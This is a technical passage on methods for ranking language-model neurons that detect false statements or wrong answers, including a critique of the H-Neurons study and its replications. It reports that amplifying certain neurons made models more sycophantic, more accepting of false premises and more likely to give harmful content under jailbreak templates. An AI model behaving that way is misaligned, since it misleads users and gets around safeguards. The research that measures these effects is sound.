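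Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how much the penalty matters for a truth classifier. They trained logistic regressions on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, with no penalty and with three penalty strengths, set by C (a smaller C means a stronger penalty). Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. They then used Jaccard overlap to compare the 30 SAE features with the largest weights in each penalized classifier to the top 30 in the unpenalized one. Jaccard overlap is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

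| Penalty setting | Jaccard overlap with no penalty | Features shared, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.62 | 23 |
| C = 0.1 | 0.43 | 18 |
| C = 0.01 | 0.07 | 4 |

They concluded that the features a logistic classifier relies on are not well defined unless someone fixes the penalty arbitrarily, and they left the logistic classifier out of their main experiments. The conclusion is slightly too strong. Each fitted classifier relies on definite features, and one penalty might have given higher accuracy on new statements, which would have been a reason to choose it. They report only training accuracy for this comparison, which can be high with almost any penalty. Still, the reported results give no good reason to prefer the top 30 from one of these classifiers to the other three lists.

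Changes in the lists may also exaggerate how much the classifier itself changed. Tiwari and colleagues do not give the angle between the weight vectors, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the weights on the 16,384 features behave like random draws from a normal distribution. Sharing 23 of the top 30 features would then correspond to a rotation of about 10 degrees, and sharing 4 to about 50 degrees. Real features are less regular, so these angles are only rough guides. They suggest that a small rotation is enough to replace a quarter of the list, because many features lie close to the cut-off, while the strongest penalty probably produced a substantially different classifier.

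One precaution is to repeat the ranking at every penalty setting that gives about equally good accuracy on held-out statements, and to report each neuron's range of ranks. A neuron that ranks high at only one setting should not be singled out as important.

### Weights compared with differences in means

Ranking neurons by the difference of means, δ = μ_true − μ_false, avoids the penalty. Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activation vectors of the true and false statements. The j-th entry of δ depends only on neuron j's activations, and there is nothing to tune.

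Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means to the logistic direction because logistic weights can mix the truth direction with a correction for other features, as in the noise-cancelling example. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and another feature along a direction that is not at right angles to it. Variation in the other feature then shifts the score of any classifier that uses the truth direction as its weights. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel this shift, which improves accuracy but moves them away from the truth direction. The difference of means stays on the truth direction if the other feature is equally common among true and false statements.

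They also use a version corrected by the covariance, Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is now the covariance within each class. This is linear discriminant analysis, a classifier from the 1930s. They prove that if the activations of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds exactly this direction. Haufe's correction multiplies the logistic weights by the covariance, so under these conditions it undoes the multiplication by Σ⁻¹ and recovers the direction of δ, the difference of means.

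The table applies the four measures to the neurons n1 = t + d and n2 = d. (For the last row it uses the overall covariance, because the covariance within each class has no inverse when two neurons share exactly the same noise.)

| Measure | n1 | n2 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × standard deviation | 2.24 | −2 | Effect on the classifier's score |
| Covariance × weights | 1 | 0 | How strongly the neuron follows the score |
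| Difference of means | 2 | 0 | Gap between its true and false averages |
| Inverse covariance × difference of means | 2 | −2 | Weight in the best linear classifier |

For a classifier fitted by least squares, Haufe's correction ranks neurons in the same order as the difference of means. Haufe and colleagues show that the corrected value is proportional to the neuron's covariance with the label. With labels of 1 and 0, and a fraction p of true statements, that covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference of means, and p(1 − p) is the same for every neuron. For logistic regression, or with a penalty, the match is only approximate.

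The version with the inverse covariance is more accurate only while the noise keeps the same structure. If n2 had its own independent noise on a new topic, also with variance 4, then n1 − n2 would contain both sources of noise, and its accuracy would be 64%, below the 69% from n1 alone. So Marks and Tegmark applied the inverse covariance only when testing on statements of the same kind as the training set, and used the plain difference of means everywhere else. The inverse is also hard to estimate. With more neurons than examples, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and the usual remedies again require choosing a setting like the penalty strength.

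The difference of means had a much larger effect than the logistic direction on LLaMA-2-13B's output, but this advantage nearly disappeared in LLaMA-2-70B. There, for classifiers trained on statements about cities, the effect of pushing false statements towards TRUE was 0.58 for the difference of means and 0.55 for logistic regression. When pushing true statements towards FALSE, logistic regression had the larger effect, 0.99 to 0.89. The difference of means can also have a large effect without representing truth. A difference of means computed from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, possibly because probability and truth were closely correlated in the test statements.

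Those experiments concern whole directions, and most of the evidence on individual neurons comes from studies of grammar. In Antverg and Belinkov's study of multilingual BERT, the model made the most use of the neurons ranked highest by difference of means, ahead of those ranked highest by classifier weights. The difference-of-means ranking was also the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number, the top 100 neurons in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common, while two random selections of that size would share about 13.

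Tiwari and colleagues used a direction closely related to the difference of means for their main experiments on truth. They fitted each activation as a sum of two effects, one for whether the statement was true and one for whether it was affirmative or negated, and used the truth effect as the direction. Fitting it requires no penalty. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but the SAE features most aligned with it had only a modest effect on the model's answers.

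Rankings are hard to compare fairly because the usual test favours those based on weights. Fan and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to identify parts of speech from the top BERT neurons in several rankings. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 95% for the L2 ranking, 92% for the difference of means and 81% for neurons chosen at random. But because the test uses a linear classifier, it favours neurons that work well together in one, including neurons that cancel noise. With 100 neurons, even a random choice reached 92%, so the test distinguishes rankings less well as the sets grow.

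The difference of means agreed most with the other rankings, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.26 for the elastic net, 0.18 for L2 and 0.02 for a random ranking. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because several rankings can share a mistake. If the true statements in a training set are also the more familiar ones, the difference of means and the classifier weights may both favour neurons that respond to familiarity.

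## Ranking neurons one at a time or by searching for a small set

A neuron's weight depends on which other neurons the classifier uses. Researchers can avoid this by scoring each neuron separately, which is fast but misses neurons that are informative only in combination. Searching for a small set of neurons that predict truth together finds some of these, but takes more computation. Both approaches compare so many neurons that some useless ones will look informative by chance.

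### Difference of means

The fastest score to compute is the size of the difference of means from the previous section, r_j = |μ_true,j − μ_false,j|. Antverg and Belinkov named this ranking Probeless because it needs no probe. With more than two labels, such as true, false and undecided, r_j is the sum of these differences over every pair of labels. Computing the scores takes one pass through the activations. For 2,000 statements and the 348,160 feed-forward neurons of Gemma 3 4B, this means adding about 700 million numbers, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds.

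Neurons with a wide range can rank too high, as in the previous section. The F-statistic corrects for this by comparing the variation between the two classes with the variation within them. With two classes, it ranks neurons in the same order as the difference of means divided by the within-class standard deviation.

Neither score detects a neuron whose average activation is the same for both labels. Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 1 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Classifying a statement as true when the activation lies between −1.57 and 1.57 is correct 74% of the time, yet r_j is zero.

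### Single-neuron AUROC

Another option is to treat each neuron's activation as a detector score and compute its AUROC. Sort all the statements by the neuron's activation and number them from 1 for the lowest. If R_j is the sum of the numbers that belong to true statements, and there are n₁ true and n₀ false statements, then

AUROC_j = (R_j − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁n₀).

For example, suppose three true statements have activations 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and two false ones have 0.5 and 0.1. Ranked from the lowest activation, the true statements are numbers 5, 4 and 2, which add up to 11. The formula gives (11 − 6)/6 = 0.83, which matches the fraction of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one has the higher activation (five of six).

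A neuron with an AUROC of 0.2 is as useful as one with 0.8, because it is reliably more active on false statements. Vankadaru and colleagues therefore ranked neurons by the folded score, max(AUROC_j, 1 − AUROC_j), which runs from 0.5 to 1. This takes slightly more computation than the difference of means, because each neuron's activations must be sorted.

AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so standardising doesn't change it and a few huge values hardly matter. It can therefore rank neurons very differently from Probeless. Suppose one neuron has activation 10 on 2% of true statements and 0 on everything else, while another has activation 0.1 on every true statement and 0 on every false one. The differences of means are 0.2 and 0.1, so Probeless ranks the first neuron higher. The AUROCs are 0.51 and 1, so AUROC ranks the second higher.

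Folded AUROC also misses the neuron whose activations differ between labels only in spread, because neither label tends to have higher activations. Mutual information would detect it, since it measures any statistical dependence between activation and label. But mutual information is slow to estimate from continuous activations, and ranking by it still evaluates each neuron separately.

No score of this kind can find neurons that are informative only together. In the noise-cancelling example, n1 = t + d and n2 = d, where t is truth and d is noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2, n1 has an AUROC of about 0.56 and n2 has 0.5. Neither neuron would rank near the top, even though n1 − n2 still gives the right answer every time.

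### How well a useless neuron can score by chance

If a neuron has no relation to truth, its AUROC on a sample is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12n₁n₀)).

With 100 true and 100 false statements, this is √(201/120,000), or about 0.041. A single useless neuron will rarely get above 0.6. But the largest of 348,160 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 348,160 independent useless neurons reaches about

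0.5 + 4.7 × 0.041 ≈ 0.69.

Folding gives each neuron two chances to score high, which raises the highest AUROC among the useless neurons to about 0.70. Around 80 of them would have a folded AUROC above 0.65, enough to fill a top-50 list. Real neurons are correlated, which reduces the effective number of draws, but the maximum falls slowly as that number shrinks. With 10,240 independent neurons, as in one layer, the maximum is still 0.66. Adding examples lowers it much more. With 1,000 statements of each kind, the best of all 348,160 useless neurons reaches only about 0.56.

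The problem is worse for sets of neurons. Suppose a researcher takes the 50 useless neurons with the highest folded scores, flips the sign of those that are more active on false statements, and adds up the standardised activations. Each neuron separates the 200 statements slightly by chance, and these separations accumulate. The sum has an AUROC above 0.99 on these statements and 0.5 on new ones.

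Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem if the researcher ranked the neurons on all 200 statements beforehand, because every statement in a test fold has already influenced the choice of neurons. The researcher has to repeat the ranking, and any choice of layer or activation measure, inside each fold using only that fold's training statements.

The simplest safeguard is to rank neurons on one set of statements and compute their AUROCs on another, keeping the direction found on the first set. A useless neuron then falls back to around 0.5. An informative neuron usually scores somewhat lower on the second set too, because luck probably helped it rank highly on the first. Checking several neurons still calls for some caution, because the best of 50 useless neurons tested on 200 new statements will typically reach 0.59.

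Label shuffling measures the effect of chance directly:

1. Assign the true and false labels to the statements at random.
2. Repeat the entire ranking and record the highest score.
3. Do this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Compare the highest score under the real labels with the recorded ones.

If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles gave a score as high as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling leaves the activations unchanged, so it accounts for correlations between neurons without assuming how many are effectively independent. When the statements come in pairs, like the two sentences about hydrogen, the labels should be swapped only within pairs so that each pair keeps one true and one false statement. A neuron can pass this test by responding to familiarity or anything else that correlates with the labels, since shuffling breaks that correlation too.

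### Adding neurons with a Gaussian model

Scoring sets of neurons is expensive because an ordinary classifier needs retraining for every set. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, estimated that choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons one after another would take about 38,000 trainings. They avoided this with a model that needs fitting only once. It assumes that the activation vectors x of each class follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with its own mean and covariance. If π is the fraction of true statements, then

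P(true | x) = πN(x; μ_true, Σ_true) / [πN(x; μ_true, Σ_true) + (1 − π)N(x; μ_false, Σ_false)],

where N(x; μ, Σ) is the normal density.

The useful property of this model is that any subset of normally distributed variables is also normally distributed. To see how well neurons 3 and 8 predict truth, we take entries 3 and 8 of each mean and the matching two-by-two block of each covariance matrix. The selection then proceeds greedily:

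1. Fit the means and covariances on training statements.
2. Score each neuron alone by the log-likelihood, the total log-probability that the model gives to the correct labels of held-out statements, and keep the best neuron.
3. Score every pair that includes this neuron, and keep the best partner.
4. Continue until the set has k neurons.

The held-out statements influenced the selection, so the final accuracy has to be measured on a third set, as it was in their experiments.

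Because each class has its own covariance, this method can select the neuron that differs only in spread. It can also select n2, the noise-cancelling neuron, once n1 is in the set. But it may never get that far if n1 looks almost useless by itself. In an extreme case, two neurons have activations of +1 or −1 at random, and a statement is true exactly when the two are equal. The pair determines the label, but neither neuron helps alone, so the greedy search has no reason to pick either of them first. (A linear classifier couldn't use this pair at all.)

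In practice, activations often don't follow a normal distribution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that their estimates of the information in a set of neurons began to fall once the set passed a certain size, although adding a neuron can never remove information. They attributed this partly to the Gaussian model's poor fit. The fit may be worse for feed-forward neurons, many of which are near zero on most inputs and occasionally very active. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) still selects neurons by predictive performance but replaces the Gaussian model.

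The covariance matrices also limit how many neurons the method can handle. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues added a prior to keep them invertible when there are more neurons than examples. Someone studying all the neurons of a current model would first have to select a smaller set using a score that takes less compute.

### Searching for the best k neurons

A k-sparse classifier is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights. The best one would show how few neurons a linear detector needs, but finding it by brute force is infeasible because a layer of 10,240 neurons contains about 9 × 10¹⁷ different sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues compared several faster ways to choose the neurons, each time training a new logistic regression on the selected ones.

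Two of the shortcuts were new. Adaptive thresholding starts with a classifier on many neurons, keeps those with the largest absolute weights, retrains on them, and repeats with a smaller number each time. Retraining matters because the best weights change as neurons are removed. Optimal sparse probing uses a method from mathematical optimisation that can rule out large groups of sets without testing each one. If the search finishes, its result is guaranteed to have a training loss no higher than that of any other set of k neurons at the chosen L2 penalty.

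The table shows results for some of the methods, averaged over all the features and models in the study. The features included part of speech and programming language, but not truth. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of examples classified as positive that are positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the classifier finds).

| Method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds |
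|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights of an L1 classifier | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

For a single neuron, the difference of means does as well as any other method. With eight neurons, the two methods that consider neurons jointly do one or two points better. Optimal sparse probing does not come first, which can happen because its guarantee applies to the training loss, not to performance on new examples. It also often reached its 60-second time limit before proving that its solution was optimal.

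These results probably understate what a joint search could find. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues searched only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means in each layer, and only the top 50 for optimal sparse probing. A proof of optimality covers only the neurons they kept. A noise-cancelling neuron like n2 has no difference of means, so it would usually have been discarded before the search began.

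The smallest sufficient set is also unreliable as a full list of the neurons that carry information about truth, because the search, like an L1 penalty, can leave out neurons that duplicate the ones it keeps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the selected neurons and searching again to find the others. If accuracy hardly falls over many rounds of this, the information is highly redundant.

When one neuron predicts truth poorly but a set of ten does well, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may spread a single truth signal over neurons that each respond to many unrelated things. Or each neuron may separate true from false statements about one topic, such as cities or chemical elements. We can tell these apart by checking which statements activate each neuron. Topic-specific neurons should respond to different statements, while neurons that share one signal should respond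 to the same ones.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Researchers had usually tested a ranking by retraining the classifier that produced it, using only the top k neurons. Antverg and Belinkov objected that high accuracy on this test could mean either that the ranking found informative neurons or that the classifier does well even with poorly chosen ones.

To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier, the study tested three rankings (by the weights of a linear classifier, by Gaussian selection and by Probeless) with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. It also tested each ranking in reverse and a random order, which made 14 combinations. The tests covered 156 cases, spanning grammatical attributes in nine languages and three layers of multilingual BERT.

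In almost half the cases, every ranking did better than the random order, which did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In many others, however, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with random or even reverse-ranked neurons than the linear classifier was with its own top neurons. In some cases the Gaussian model fitted the activations so badly that the linear classifier beat it even when using a random or reversed ranking. Testing each ranking only with its own classifier would therefore have confused the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier.

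The Gaussian classifier was more accurate overall but also less selective. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A classifier can do well on the control task only by memorising words, so some of the Gaussian classifier's advantage probably came from memorisation.

With the classifier held fixed, the best ranking depended on the number of neurons. For small sets, even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with the ranking by its own weights. For larger sets, the ranking by linear weights was better, perhaps because the greedy search behind the Gaussian ranking considers a smaller fraction of the possible sets as the number of neurons grows. The Probeless ranking was usually third.

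The language model made the most use of the neurons that Probeless ranked highest. Antverg and Belinkov shifted the selected neurons from their average under one label towards their average under another, and counted how often the model then predicted the same word with the intended attribute changed. For Spanish gender in layer 2, this happened in 37% of predictions with 50 neurons from Probeless, 29% with 50 from the linear ranking, and 25% with 80 from the Gaussian ranking.

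This test somewhat favours Probeless. Each neuron is shifted in proportion to its difference of means, so Probeless selects exactly the neurons that the intervention moves furthest. This is a milder version of the problem the paper identified in earlier work, where the test resembled the ranking method. In XLM-R, a second multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless. Probeless was ahead again in most tests on models trained for a single language.

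### Comparing rankings by vote

There is no list of the neurons that truly represent a concept, so Fan and colleagues instead used a voting scheme that gives a ranking method a high score when other methods also select its top neurons. One of their two scores is the average overlap given in the previous section. The other resembles the Borda count, an election method in which a first choice earns more points than a tenth.

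The paper reports that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this holds only for some of the best-scoring methods. Probeless shared up to 66% of its top neurons with the elastic net, which shared up to 64% with the L1 classifier. The L2 classifier never shared more than 29% with any other method, and Gaussian selection shared few of its top neurons with any of them.

Even the high scores are hard to interpret, because the elastic net and the L1 classifier minimise almost the same quantity, with the same L1 strength in these experiments. They therefore select similar neurons and raise each other's scores in the vote. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could skew the vote, and that a method which finds different but equally valid neurons would score badly. This may be why Gaussian selection scored low, since it did well on small sets in Antverg and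 Belinkov's accuracy tests. The agreement between Probeless and the elastic net is more interesting, because the methods are quite different.

Both comparisons are now dated. They cover grammatical and semantic properties of words in BERT and similar models from 2018 to 2020, and they rank coordinates of each layer's output rather than feed-forward neurons. The warning about testing a ranking with its own classifier applies to any label, but the relative performance of the methods may be different for truth.

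### What tests with truth labels show

The closest tests with truth labels compare a single ranking with other sets of neurons rather than swapping rankings and classifiers. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) scores feed-forward neurons one by one on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false completions of factual sentences, and trains linear classifiers on as many top neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. In three models, classifiers trained on the lowest-ranked neurons performed close to chance. These neurons barely vary, which could explain the result, so *NeuroActiSep* also tests a second control set of neurons with low scores but high variance. Classifiers trained on this set still had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.60, well below those of the top neurons.

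The ranking therefore identifies uninformative neurons, but random sets of the same size had a higher average AUROC than the top-ranked neurons in all three models. This is probably because neurons with high individual scores tend to carry the same signal, while a random set includes more varied signals and neurons that cancel noise. Ranking seems to help only with small sets. For wrong answers to medical questions, Vankadaru and colleagues found that top-ranked neurons outperformed random ones mainly when there were fewer than about 50.

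Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a "falsehood" neuron on CounterFact but did not find one. Classifiers using only a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspected that even this classifier was detecting the model's confusion at an unexpected completion rather than falsehood. Larger and newer models may represent truth in fewer neurons, but this result is a reason not to expect small sets of neurons to work as well for truth as they do for French text or programming languages.

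### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on what the ranking is for. Learning what an existing detector depends on requires examining its own weights. The methods in this section are for other purposes.

| Question | Method | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons differ most, on average, between true and false statements? | Difference of means | Differences in spread; neurons that help only in combination |
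| Which neuron alone best orders statements by truth? | Folded AUROC | The same |
| Which few neurons predict truth together, allowing for differences in spread? | Gaussian selection | Neurons with a poor fit to a normal distribution; pairs in which neither helps alone |
| How few neurons does a linear detector need? | k-sparse classifier with adaptive thresholding | Redundant neurons; anything removed by the initial filter |

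For a first look at a new model, it makes sense to calculate both the difference of means and the folded AUROC for every neuron, since they need little computation and err in different ways. A neuron that ranks high on only one of them probably has either rare, very large activations or a small but consistent difference between the labels, and a histogram of its activations will show which.

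## Selecting neurons with a sparse classifier and checking the selection

Gao and colleagues used an L1 classifier to select a small set of neurons, which they call H-Neurons. They tested whether these neurons detect wrong answers, whether scaling them changes the model's behaviour, and whether they already predict errors before instruction tuning. Cavus and colleagues later repeated the selection on one of the same models and checked how much the selected neurons depended on the training sample, the penalty and the dataset. The detection results mostly held up in these checks, but the claim that the signal is located in these particular neurons did not.

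### From sampled answers to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues selected the neurons as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to each TriviaQA question.
2. Keep a question only if all ten answers are correct, or if all ten are wrong and none is a refusal. Collect 1,000 examples of each kind.
3. Average CETT separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens, which gives two training examples per response, and label only the answer tokens of wrong responses 1.
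4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all feed-forward neurons.
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights.

The second step is needed because a model that usually answers a question correctly may still get it wrong by chance in a single sample. This step also removes every question with mixed answers, so the classifier trains only on questions the model consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong. The printed formula for the labels assigns 1 to correct answers, which contradicts the text and is presumably a typo.

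Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximized the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the language model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included TriviaQA performance to keep out neurons that the model needs for everything. The list of neurons therefore depends partly on an intervention. If suppressing the final set does little harm to TriviaQA performance, that isn't an independent finding, because they chose the set partly for that property.

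The selected neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand of all feed-forward neurons in the six models. In Gemma 3 4B the share was 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 neurons out of 348,160.

### How well the selected neurons detect wrong answers

For the test, Gao and colleagues sampled one answer per question and gave the classifier only the answer tokens. They trained it only on TriviaQA but tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets: NQ-Open (general questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist (questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap"). For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent with the selected neurons, then with random ones.

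| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
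| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

On the three sets of real questions, the selected neurons scored 7 to 20 points higher than random ones in every model. Results on invented entities vary much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random ones, although Gao and colleagues write that their selected neurons do better than random ones across all models and settings. That model has only about nine selected neurons, which may be too few to cover a new kind of error. In Mistral-7B, even random neurons scored 80.9%. The only good response to a question about a medicine that doesn't exist is presumably to decline, and declining looks so different from naming a manufacturer that many neurons could distinguish the two.

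Random neurons are a weak baseline because most of a model's neurons have little to do with whether an answer is right. Outperforming them shows that the selection found informative neurons, but not whether another 35 neurons, chosen just as carefully, would have done as well.

The detection result has been easy to reproduce on Gemma 3 4B. *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a self-published replication, reports 38 selected neurons and an accuracy of 76.5% on 780 test questions that do not overlap with the training set, almost the same as the original 76.9%. The AUROC was 0.843. *Week 2*, a progress report from the same project, reports that 36 of the 38 neurons tracked the length of the response more strongly than its truthfulness when the replication averaged CETT over whole responses instead of answer tokens.

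### Scaling the selected neurons

Gao and colleagues tested whether the model uses the neurons by multiplying the neurons' activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model generated text. Setting α to 0 turns the neurons off, and setting it to 1 changes nothing. Each neuron contributes so little to its layer's output that multiplying its activation by α multiplies its CETT by almost exactly α.

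They expected the effect to go beyond factual errors. Their hypothesis is that a model gives wrong answers partly out of over-compliance, a tendency to supply what the user seems to want even at the expense of truth or safety. They therefore measured how often each model complied in four situations:

- The question has a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and the model answers without correcting it.
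- The prompt contains made-up information, and the model answers from it instead of from what it knows.
- The user replies to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong one.
- The user wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak template, and the model provides harmful content.

Compliance generally rose with α in all four. It rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Some curves were uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, the tendency to give in to the user's doubts first rose and then fell, perhaps because tripling the activations pushes the model into states it never reaches in normal operation.

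Gao and colleagues report no such curves for random neurons, so their results cannot rule out that disturbing any small set of neurons makes a model more compliant. The Gemma replication includes this control for two of the four situations. With made-up information in the prompt, scaling the 38 selected neurons raised compliance by 2.09 points per unit of α (95% interval 1.38 to 2.83), while scaling eight random sets of 38 neurons raised it by an average of 0.02 points (interval −0.11 to 0.16). With false premises, the increase was 1.55 points per unit for the selected neurons, and the interval for three random sets was −0.40 to 0.38. This is good evidence that scaling the selected neurons has an effect that scaling random ones does not, at least in one model.

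However, the effect is small and comes from few questions. Raising α from 0 to 3 increased compliance with made-up information from 64.2% to 70.5%. Of the 1,000 test questions, 600 led to compliance at every value of α and 262 never did, so the whole change came from the other 138.

Detection quality was also a poor predictor of how much manipulation changed compliance. The replication found SAE features that detected wrong answers about as well as the neurons did, with an AUROC of 0.848, but manipulating them changed compliance by only 0.12 to 0.16 points per unit.

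In the replication, the result for harmful requests depended on the response length limit and the scoring method. Gao and colleagues cut responses off after 256 tokens, and with the same limit the replication also found a rise in harmful responses, of 6.2 points. But the model opened with longer disclaimers when the neurons were off, so the cut-off more often removed the harmful part before the judge could see it. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the rise shrank to 3.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 7.2. In a later analysis, one scoring scheme for the judge gave a clear increase in harmful responses and another did not.

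The other problem is that one prompt asked for the exact answer, but the scoring program looked for the letter of a multiple-choice option. At α = 3 the model wrote out the answer text more often, and the number of responses the program could not read grew from 9 to 150. Compliance seemed to drop to 63.6%, but matching the text of the unreadable answers to the options raised the figure to 72.1%. A change in format alone can look like a change in truthfulness, so experimenters should count unreadable responses at every value of α.

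None of the four situations measures whether turning the neurons down makes a model's answers to ordinary questions more accurate, though the name "hallucination neurons" suggests it would. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons does not give effective control.

### Transfer to base models

To find out when H-Neurons arise, Gao and colleagues took the classifiers they had trained on instruction-tuned models and applied them, unchanged, to the base models, which had been pre-trained to predict text but not yet tuned to respond to requests. They ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the output at the first line break so that the base models would also give short answers. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a fixed cut-off between right and wrong answers, because tuning can shift the general level of activations and make such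 a cut-off unreliable.

The AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and exceeded 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues also compared each neuron's input and output weights before and after tuning, and ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). A group of neurons that changed as much as any others would have an average rank of 0.5. H-Neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

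These results show that the selected neurons already carry information about errors in the base model. They give weaker support to the claim that hallucination originates in these neurons during pre-training. If instruction tuning leaves the function of most neurons largely unchanged, a classifier trained on almost any informative set of neurons would transfer. A classifier trained on other informative neurons would have been a useful comparison. The transfer also does not show that the neurons influence the base model's answers.

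### Repeating the selection on Gemma

Cavus and colleagues worked with Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Like the original, their procedure samples ten answers and keeps only questions with ten right or ten wrong. It differs in several details that affect the result:

- They fixed the L1 penalty at C = 1 instead of tuning it.
- They kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, so their sets may include neurons that are more active on correct answers.
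- They counted refusals as wrong answers. A question that the model declines ten times therefore has the same label as one on which it invents an answer ten times.

In Gemma, the procedure selected nine neurons on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.811), eight on BioASQ (0.974) and four on NQ-Open (0.628). MedGemma's AUROC was lower on all three datasets, at 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that these results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ. They subtract 0.5, the AUROC of guessing, from their AUROCs to get gaps of 0.311 and 0.474, and compare these with the original gaps of 0.149 and 0.150. But the original gaps are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons. Using AUROC instead of accuracy and guessing instead of random neurons both make the newer gaps larger, because an AUROC is often higher than the accuracy of the same classifier, and random neurons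 do better than guessing. The paper also attributes the original gaps to a different model family, although they exactly match the Gemma-3-4B row of the original table.

Balanced accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It is the average of the classifier's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, and it equals ordinary accuracy on a test set with equally many of each, such as Gao and colleagues used. Both studies trained a Gemma classifier on TriviaQA and tested it on all three sets:

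| Test questions | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

Detection replicates with fewer neurons, but it is not stronger overall, because the newer classifier is worse on two sets and better on one.

### The five checks

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a sparse classifier has located a behaviour in particular neurons:

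1. Compute each selected neuron's correlation with every unselected neuron across the training examples, and record the largest absolute value. If more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a partner above 0.7, the classifier may have picked one of several interchangeable neurons.
2. Draw at least five bootstrap samples, each as large as the training set and drawn from it with replacement. Repeat the selection on each sample and average the Jaccard overlap over all pairs. A value below 0.7 means the list depends heavily on the training examples.
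3. Fit the classifier again with an L2 penalty, and take as many of its top neurons as the L1 classifier selected. Sharing fewer than half is a warning sign.
4. Suppress and amplify the selected neurons, and compare the effect with that of random neurons, taking the same number from each layer.
5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models, and count the neurons in common. An overlap at or near zero suggests that the list is specific to one dataset or model.

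Cavus and colleagues call these thresholds empirical guidelines, and an overlap of 0.69 is no different in practice from one of 0.71. The table gives the results of the first three checks on Gemma 3 4B. The TriviaQA results come from a second run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a partner above 0.7 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
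| Bootstrap Jaccard overlap | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of L1 neurons also in the L2 list | 10% | 25% | 0% |

### Correlation with unselected neurons

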